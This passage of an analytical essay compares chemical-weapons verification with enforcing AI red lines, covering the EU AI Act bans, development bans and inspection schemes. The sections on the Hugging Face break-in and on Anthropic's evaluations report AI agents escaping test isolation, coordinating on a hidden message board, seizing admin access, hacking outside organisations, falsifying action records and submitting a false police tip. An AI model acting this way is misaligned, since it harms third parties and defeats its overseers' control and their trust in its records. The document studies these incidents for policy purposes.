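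Fear of retaliation mattered, since both sides had gas and could drop it on cities. But Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that deterrence alone does not explain why states have refrained from using chemical weapons. The Pacific war supports them. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, yet American troops attacked its island garrisons without using any. Germany is a harder case. It had secretly made thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, while the Allies had no nerve agent and did not discover Germany's until the war was ending. German leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. If that suspicion helped restrain them, secrecy about production helped preserve the ban on use.

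Low military value explains much of the later pattern. Gas works badly against troops with masks and training, and Iraq and Syria used it mostly against people who had little protection. But many of those people also had no gas to retaliate with, so the attacks also fit the explanation that fear of retaliation prevents use. We cannot tell from these cases which mattered more.

The political scientist Richard Price (2013), who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argued two months after Ghouta that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, which suggested that nobody could admit to it and still hope to be accepted as a legitimate government. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price makes a similar point about earlier users, whose refusal to acknowledge their attacks helped mark the weapons as aberrant.

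Denial is good evidence that admitting an attack would harm the government, but a government that feared only sanctions or air strikes would deny it too. Price's argument is also hard to refute if it treats restraint as evidence that the taboo is strong and a denied attack as strengthening it further. All ten attacks that international investigators later attributed to the Syrian government came after Price wrote. The taboo may have influenced the government's statements about gas more than its use of gas.

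The most direct evidence that visibility matters is Iraq's decision in 1991 to use sarin instead of mustard agent, whose traces last longer. Syria's later reliance on chlorine may reflect the same thinking. In these cases the risk of detection seems to have changed the choice of weapon without preventing the attacks.

The other restraints probably depend on visibility, because no one can retaliate for an attack or condemn it without knowing that it happened.

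### When inspections reveal too much

Governments seldom let inspectors go everywhere, although doing so could solve the problem of hidden production. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that an inspector who can confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement needs enough access to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable.

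Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can share that saving as a reward for compliance. The potential cheat complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the agreement. W is what the cheat can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it can expect if punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the discount for waiting until the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. The more decisive the weapon and the faster a state can make it, the better the monitoring has to be.

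That sets a minimum for τ. The maximum comes from the other danger, that the inspecting state will use what it learns to attack or outarm the inspected state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement needs a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any access giving more than a 40 per cent chance would expose the inspected state to attack. Then no inspection scheme can satisfy both sides. If better procedures raise the safe limit to 70 per cent, any scheme with a chance of detection between 60 and 70 per cent will work.

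Coe and Vaynman find both success and failure in the history of arms control. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers were unlikely to miss a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit air forces because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how unprepared it was for war. Production can therefore be easy to see when the product is large and slow to build.

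The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, because both worried about opening their weapons factories to inspectors. Their solution included a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a plant without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

Iraq after 1991 is an example of inspections failing. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to question its staff and search his palaces, but those visits could also have helped someone overthrow or kill him. Saddam's fear of this was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting his opponents. In captured recordings, senior Iraqi officials discuss the risk that inspections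 would pose to the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it still had weapons.

This convincingly explains much of Iraq's behaviour after it had destroyed its stocks. The further claim that there would have been no war without this trade-off is less convincing, because UN inspectors returned in late 2002 with much better access and the United States invaded anyway. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the broader question of why adversaries negotiate at all, which comes before the question of how to monitor an agreement.

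The model also fits secret chemical programmes imperfectly. In the model, everyone learns at once when a state succeeds in arming, because the newly armed state wants to exploit its strength in bargaining. Syria and Russia instead hid the weapons they had. Inspectors of such a government have to find finished weapons as well as unfinished programmes, so an agreement needs better monitoring than the formula implies.

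### How closely weapons resemble civilian goods

The difficulty of inspection also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the physical object, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more military and commercial secrets when integration is high.

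The prospects for an agreement are therefore worst when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart but the technology has few civilian ones, governments can accept intrusive inspections because they have less to lose. Governments can also avoid the problem by banning only conduct that others can observe. Vaynman and Volpe see the Geneva Protocol as an example.

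They rate chemical technology as having military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, and as little integrated into the armed forces but highly integrated into the economy. During the CWC negotiations, companies worried about their trade secrets. But the chemical industry was already used to government inspectors, and by the 1990s its established processes held few secrets that would have helped a competitor. Negotiators also let the inspected side lock away data and cover sensitive equipment.

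Biotechnology gets the same three ratings but had a different outcome. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it in ways that other governments struggled to detect. Companies with valuable new research later opposed inspections, and an attempt to add a verification protocol failed. This supports the view that production bans are fragile when nobody can check them. It also shows a weakness in the theory, because the two scales do not distinguish chemicals from biotechnology. To explain the different outcomes, Vaynman and Volpe also have to consider each industry's age and how much regulation it already faced.

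### Chlorine, sarin and Novichok

A single rating for chemical technology also hides large differences between the weapons. The main obstacle to controlling chlorine is that a visit to a waterworks would prove very little. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off matters less here, because the visit would reveal few military secrets. Governments can realistically police chlorine only when someone fits it to a weapon or releases it, so in practice its control depends mostly on the ban on use.

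Sarin, by contrast, has so few civilian uses that a production ban costs industry little, and a sample from inside the plant can prove a breach. But inspectors have to reach the right building first, which they could not do in Syria under Assad.

Novichok agents have no known peaceful use either, but this supports a production ban less than both theories might seem to imply, because the Soviet government wanted binary ingredients that resembled industrial chemicals. Distinguishability is therefore partly a choice, because a government that expects inspections can design a weapon to defeat them. An assassination also requires only a tiny quantity. If journalists are right about the contacts between Russian laboratories and Unit 29155, inspectors who followed the evidence would expose an intelligence service as well as a weapon, so Russia would have to accept the most intrusive inspections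 where it has most to hide.

### Can a use ban last while stocks remain?

At the 1925 conference on the arms trade, the United States first proposed to ban exports of poison gas. As Zanders recounts, nearly all the delegates on the military committee thought this would have little value without a ban on chemical warfare. Countries with a chemical industry would keep their gas, and the others would be unable to buy any. The materials also had too many civilian uses. The conference therefore adopted the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war.

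Seven years later, experts from ten states considered whether governments could also ban preparations for chemical warfare. They doubted it in the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932). Foreign inspectors would have to enter chemical factories all over the world, which would badly compromise commercial secrecy, and a government might still deceive them about what its factories could make. Even an industrial country without stocks could convert its factories to make gas once war began, so a ban would only delay the use of gas. The experts thought it practical to investigate attacks, and drew up a procedure for urgent inquiries into whether someone had used a banned weapon.

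They were right about the power of the chemical industry but underrated the value of delay. A government that must first convert a factory gives its opponents more time to issue masks and other states more time to threaten a response, whereas one with filled shells can attack on the day it decides to. The delay almost disappears for chlorine, which is already in commercial cylinders.

The Geneva Protocol lasted about 70 years without a production ban, which shows that a ban on use alone can survive. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* notes that more than 50 of those years passed before negotiations on a much fuller treaty began. But the Protocol did little to protect states without gas of their own. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. When stockpiles are legal, a state that fears such an attack has good reason to build its own, which gives more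 governments the means to break the ban on use.

By giving up their stocks, CWC members have also given up the threat to reply with gas, a threat that probably helped to restrain Germany and Britain. To meet the deterrence condition set out at the start, other penalties, such as sanctions, prosecution or conventional bombing, have to replace it. The Syrian government's opponents at home never had that threat, and foreign governments supplied a substitute only occasionally.

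For such people, a production ban is worth having even if states sometimes break it. Without one, Syria could have kept the chemicals it surrendered and used them in later attacks, and investigators would have had no sample to use in tracing the sarin at Khan Shaykhun.

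## AI bans on uses, and the traces a breach leaves

A use-based red line is a ban on doing a specified thing with an AI system, whoever built the system and whatever else it can do. It resembles the rule on tear gas, which police may keep but soldiers may not use in battle. Some breaches are easy to see, as when a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself online. But someone scored as a bad risk by a hidden system may never learn of it, so a ban on such scoring may be as hard to enforce as a ban on secret chemical weapons factories.

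### What the EU prohibits

The main list of such bans in European law is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It began with eight prohibitions:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting their age, disability or poverty in such ways
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them
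- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with exceptions

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

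Most of these rules apply to placing a system on the market and putting it into service as well as to using it, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company can therefore breach Article 5 by selling a product before any customer has harmed anyone with it. But for live facial recognition, Article 5 restricts only its use by the police. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market.

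The newest prohibition covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. It followed global outrage over images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

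Under the deal described in Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not market a system meant to make such content, or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban also covers those who deploy a system to make it. The reasonable-measures requirement will probably cause the most disputes, because it applies to general image generators. A single picture proves only that the safeguards failed once, which doesn't make them unreasonable.

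### Weapons and nuclear command

The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, and bans on their use are mostly still proposals. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty covering autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The treaty would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but no treaty yet bans autonomous weapons.

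In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

### Which breaches outsiders can see

| Use | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can see | Who holds the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Newly banned in the EU | The image and its victim | Whoever runs the image generator |
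| Break-ins by AI agents | Generally illegal under ordinary computer crime laws | Damage, and the victim's logs | Whoever runs the agents |
| Manipulation, scoring and emotion reading | Banned in the EU in the forms Article 5 describes | Often nothing | The company or agency using the system |
| Live facial recognition by police | Banned in the EU, with exceptions | Cameras | The police |
| Autonomous strikes | No treaty ban | Wreckage and casualties | The attacking army |
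| AI control over a nuclear launch | Political statement only | Nothing before a launch | The nuclear command |

People can be in a prohibited database for years without knowing it. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces access to search them. Most of the people in the photographs had no way to find out until the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. European regulators later fined Clearview under data protection law.

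Hidden scoring can also show up in statistics when no individual victim could notice it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender secretly marks down applicants who post about politics. It approves 50 per cent of them and 60 per cent of other, otherwise similar applicants. Of every 100 political posters, the lender rejects 50, but it would have rejected 40 of those anyway. None of the 50 can tell why they failed. A researcher with records of 1,000 applicants from each group would expect chance to produce a typical gap of only about

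√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The real gap of 10 points is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be an accident. But the researcher needs the lender's records, and the gap alone would not prove that an AI system had caused it.

Other governments can easily see an attack by an autonomous weapon, but they may not be able to tell that it broke a ban. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel described as an autonomous weapon. The panel published no evidence that any drone had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to authorise an attack. The debris would probably have looked the same whether a human or the drone chose the target. In the condition set out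 earlier, *d* is close to 1 for such a strike, but *a* is low because other governments cannot tell which of them chose it.

A ban on AI in nuclear command is even harder to check. The evidence would be software inside one of the most secret systems a government has, and an inspector who could examine it might also learn how to disable the country's deterrent. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off for weapons inspections, and it applies here even though the ban is formally on use.

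### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where researchers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion because an AI tool was sorting its security alerts, and several alerts together indicated a compromise. The company then used other AI tools to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events.

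The logs indicated that the intruder was a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but did not show which model powered them. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It did not yet know that the intruder was its own software when, according to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

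On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems, which staff traced to the hacking tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The match resembles the one between the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun and Syria's stockpile, except that the responsible party started the comparison. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, but the name alone would not have ruled out an outsider who had first broken into OpenAI.

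OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source of the breach on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The drafters of a red line against using AI for cyberattacks would therefore need to decide whether it covers attacks that nobody ordered. If it covered only deliberate attacks, investigators would have to prove what the company's staff intended as well as what its agents did.

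### What the break-in revealed about OpenAI

The damage at Hugging Face led OpenAI to disclose events that outsiders could not have seen. According to its report, agents began leaving messages for one another in May on an improvised message board inside the company's research systems. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline and made repairs. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

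OpenAI had thus detected parts of the problem at least six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. The Japanese police failed in a similar way in 1994, when several forces each held part of the evidence against Aum. The public first heard of the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI described it at a security conference (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The incident also revealed an unreleased research model, which had done most of the hacking.

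On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations (Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). OpenAI's admission may well have prompted the review, and it gave Anthropic a clearer idea of what to look for.

Still, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from activity on its own systems, not from anything Hugging Face told it. OpenAI would probably have discovered that its agents were out of control even if they had never attacked anyone else, but it is less clear that the public would have learned about it.

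### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, while OpenAI still did not know what its agents had done, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which had a police form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, notes that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had forbidden destructive submissions but not filling in forms.

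Nobody in Philadelphia noticed the tip, which the police site marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026), 72 days after the submission. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

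The victim had a written record of this act from the first night, but it was of little use as evidence. Police expect some false tips from mistaken or dishonest people, and a false tip from a machine looks much like those. Even if a detective had received the tip and disproved it, the text would not have shown that an AI system wrote it. Attribution was easy only because Anthropic had kept the logs, searched them and reported what it found.

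The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some others also involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal effects.

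### Comparing the forensic tools

A victim's logs are usually the best evidence that an attack happened. Hugging Face could reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the stolen credentials without the attacker's help. The logs are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because they record an account or server that the attacker may have stolen or rented.

Analysts can also compare malicious software with earlier examples, much as chemists compare impurities in sarin. A close match may point to a known group, but other attackers can copy the code. AI will probably weaken this method, since unrelated people who use the same model may produce similar programs. Hugging Face recognised signs of a tool for security research but could not tell whether the tool used a commercial model or a freely downloadable one.

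Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including pictures and video, and deepfakes must also carry labels (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A mark may identify the generator that produced an image, but not necessarily the person who requested it. People who make abusive images have good reason to remove the mark or use a generator that adds none, so a missing mark is not evidence that a picture is real. Marks help most when an offender is careless or when regulators want to know which product keeps producing illegal images.

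Provider records can connect an act to a user, an instruction and a model. They are often the strongest evidence, but the provider may be the party under suspicion. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no outside provider has a record.

Large collections of records are also hard to search. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If an automated search wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 100,000, a collection of that size would produce about 4,800 false alarms, and staff would have to examine them all to find a handful of real cases.

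AI systems may tamper with the records too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied OpenAI's agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsifications were all small and seem to have been meant mainly to fool an automated marking system. But a company's records are less reliable evidence if the software under investigation can alter them.

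METR's inquiry was a real but limited check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI defined the period and questions in scope and could redact non-public information. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they relied heavily on AI to read. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It said OpenAI had been very forthcoming and that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions.

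METR also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing the report, it considered that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. One proposed a law requiring companies to submit to outside investigation after serious incidents. That would address the main weakness of the present arrangement, which works only when the company agrees to it. The OPCW had the same problem with Syria, which kept the cylinders from Douma and later reported them destroyed.

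### When the police may use facial recognition anyway

Because Article 5 has law-enforcement exceptions, proof that police used live facial recognition may not settle whether they breached the ban. The legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, allows such use for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass a law allowing such use.

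A passer-by sees the same cameras whether the police are using them lawfully or not. Lawfulness depends on whom the software is looking for and who approved the search. Police normally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a court or independent authority. In an urgent case they can start first and apply within 24 hours, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide to the Act. Records of these assessments and permissions could resolve many disputes, but the public usually cannot see them. Police systems are listed in a closed section of the EU's register, and the annual reports on their use contain only aggregated data.

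Suppose police scan faces in the crowd at a demonstration and say they feared a bombing. The search may have been lawful if the threat was genuine, even though no bomb went off, but it was illegal if the threat was a pretext for identifying protesters. The video would look the same in either case. After the Moscow theatre siege, doctors could at least tell from the victims' symptoms that they had been drugged, whereas the demonstrators would feel nothing when they were scanned.

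The wording leaves other gaps. The ban covers "real-time" identification, while police may search recorded footage later under looser conditions. The Act counts short delays as real time so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long a delay can be and still count. The ban on predicting crimes applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A police force could add one other fact, and an outsider would need access to the system to find out whether that fact affected the prediction.

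A government could also give the task to its intelligence service. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, so even a leaked recording of the service identifying every protester in the square would not prove a breach of Article 5.

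## AI bans on development, and what outsiders could detect

A development-based red line bans building, training or possessing a specified kind of AI system, whatever its owner intends to do with it. A company that trained such a system would break the ban even if nobody outside the company ever used the system or knew it existed. The CWC's ban on producing chemical weapons is similar in this respect.

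### Who wants to ban development

The best-known proposed ban concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's newsletter soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

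The institute's reasons range from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. The case for acting during development depends mostly on the danger that people lose control of AI. If a system can outwit the people running it, a rule about how they may use it comes too late. Anyone who doubts that such a system is possible, or that it would be hard to control, has much less reason to prefer a ban on development to rules on use.

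Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty with the same aim, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The coalition would also stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training the same system on fewer chips might do both. In 1920 the League of Nations' military experts thought a ban on laboratory research into gas was out of the question, and the proposed ban on AI research would be no easier to police. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

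The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but does not specify any. The IPU, an organisation of national parliaments, describes the campaign as covering both what AI people may build and what they may use it for. The campaign's separate list of examples includes uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, and one item that is clearly about development, self-improvement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier declaration, also lists autonomous replication or improvement. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign called for.

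### The case for regulating uses instead

The same AI model can teach algebra, write software and find security holes. Banning its development would remove the good uses along with the bad, whereas society loses almost nothing by banning sarin. The CWC's test of purpose, type and quantity does not transfer well to AI, because a developer's purpose may be to sell a general-purpose model, and anyone with one copy can make more.

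Development rules also cost money. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposal to apply safety rules to models above a certain amount of computation, saying it could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This objection is weaker against a ban on only the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway, but it becomes stronger as the threshold falls.

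The hardest problem is defining the forbidden system. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a law would need a measurable warning sign that appears earlier. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits on this loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

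Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that companies should share such data but objected to using loss alone, because it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A ban on any model with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

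Self-improvement is no easier to define. AI already does some of the work of AI research, so a complete ban on AI improving AI would stop ordinary development. If the rule instead required a person to approve each step, a company could comply by having someone click a button without reading anything.

American states have mostly avoided this problem by asking for information. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. These laws can help outsiders learn what companies are building, whether or not anyone later bans it.

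### From chips to release

Different observers can learn different things at each stage of an AI system's life. The table assumes that inspectors and testers have permission to enter or examine the system, which they usually do not have today.

| Stage | Satellites and power records | Chip sales | Inspectors | Staff | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Large buildings, heat and heavy electricity use | The first buyer | The number and type of chips | Sites missing from a declaration | Nothing |
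| Training | That a site is busy, and perhaps the type of work | A rough limit on the possible scale | Whether records match the work done | What the company is really training | Abilities of early versions |
| Internal use | Little that sets it apart from other work | Nothing new | Which models are running | Who uses the model, and for what | Abilities and safeguards |
| Copying | Nothing | Nothing | Transfers over monitored networks | That somebody moved or took a copy | Nothing |
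| Release | Nothing new | Nothing new | Whether the product is the declared model | Tests the company skipped | Behaviour, but not training history |

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find because they cost billions of dollars, contain thousands of specialised chips and need a great deal of electricity. A developer could still put one underground or underwater, or spread a training run over many smaller sites. Finding a data centre also reveals little about the work inside. Power measurements may distinguish training from use of a finished model, but they do not show whether a particular training run is forbidden.

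Internal use is much harder to see, because a company can run a finished model on its own computers for months before selling access to it. The graphs that Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 included three unreleased Claude models, from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The November model scored well above the best one that customers could use. OpenAI's data also included an unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from that data that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Outsiders could not have calculated this before OpenAI chose to publish the data.

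A finished model is a set of files, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. Serving a copy to millions of people takes many chips, which inspectors might notice, but serving a small group takes far fewer.

After a model is released, anyone with access can test how it behaves. But a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a safer version, and the tests would not cover models it had not released.

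### How inspectors could check a declaration

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out in detail how governments could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Their plan starts, like the CWC's, with declarations. Owners would confidentially report their large computing clusters and what they used them for, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would then have four things to establish:

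1. The declared work really took place as described.
2. The work complied with the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. There were no large undeclared clusters.

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trusted and seeing whether the results nearly matched. They could look for undeclared work by comparing the electricity a cluster used with what the declared work should have needed. They could look for hidden clusters by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction.

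The system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false training record but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, a cheat will build the hidden cluster. Routine OPCW inspections have the same weakness, since they cover only declared sites.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks.

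| Layer | What it would do | Status in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make a chip keep a signed record of its work | Basic features exist, but probably not securely enough |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | A design; the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Compare a cluster's physical activity with the declared work | A design with unsolved technical problems |
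| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff protected ways to report a breach | Familiar from other fields and quick to set up |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Familiar from other fields and quick to set up |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already exists, but its effectiveness is unclear |

Parts of the technical layers have moved past the design stage. Programmers have released a limited version of the signed records, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of commercial chips. A flaw built into the hardware could mean replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

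Besides a telephone line, the whistleblower programme would give staff confidential access to some of their employer's declarations, so they could tell if these were false. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for the employer to isolate anyone who wanted to talk, and rewards could encourage people to come forward.

Six layers may add less protection than expected if several can fail together. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time if they failed independently, but only 50 per cent of the time if they always failed together. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on people being willing to talk, so a government that frightens its engineers could weaken all three at once. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which may overstate their independence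 in a police state.

Proposals from 2026 focus on placing outsiders inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside assessments have already begun. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

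Embedded evaluators could see internal models that satellites can't detect. But Anthropic's plan is voluntary, and a company that meant to break a ban would be the least likely to invite them. Openness also has disadvantages for honest companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's measurements gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Governments would also worry about revealing military secrets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control.

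### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Many proposals rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance, and inspectors could partly check it against the chips and electricity used. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

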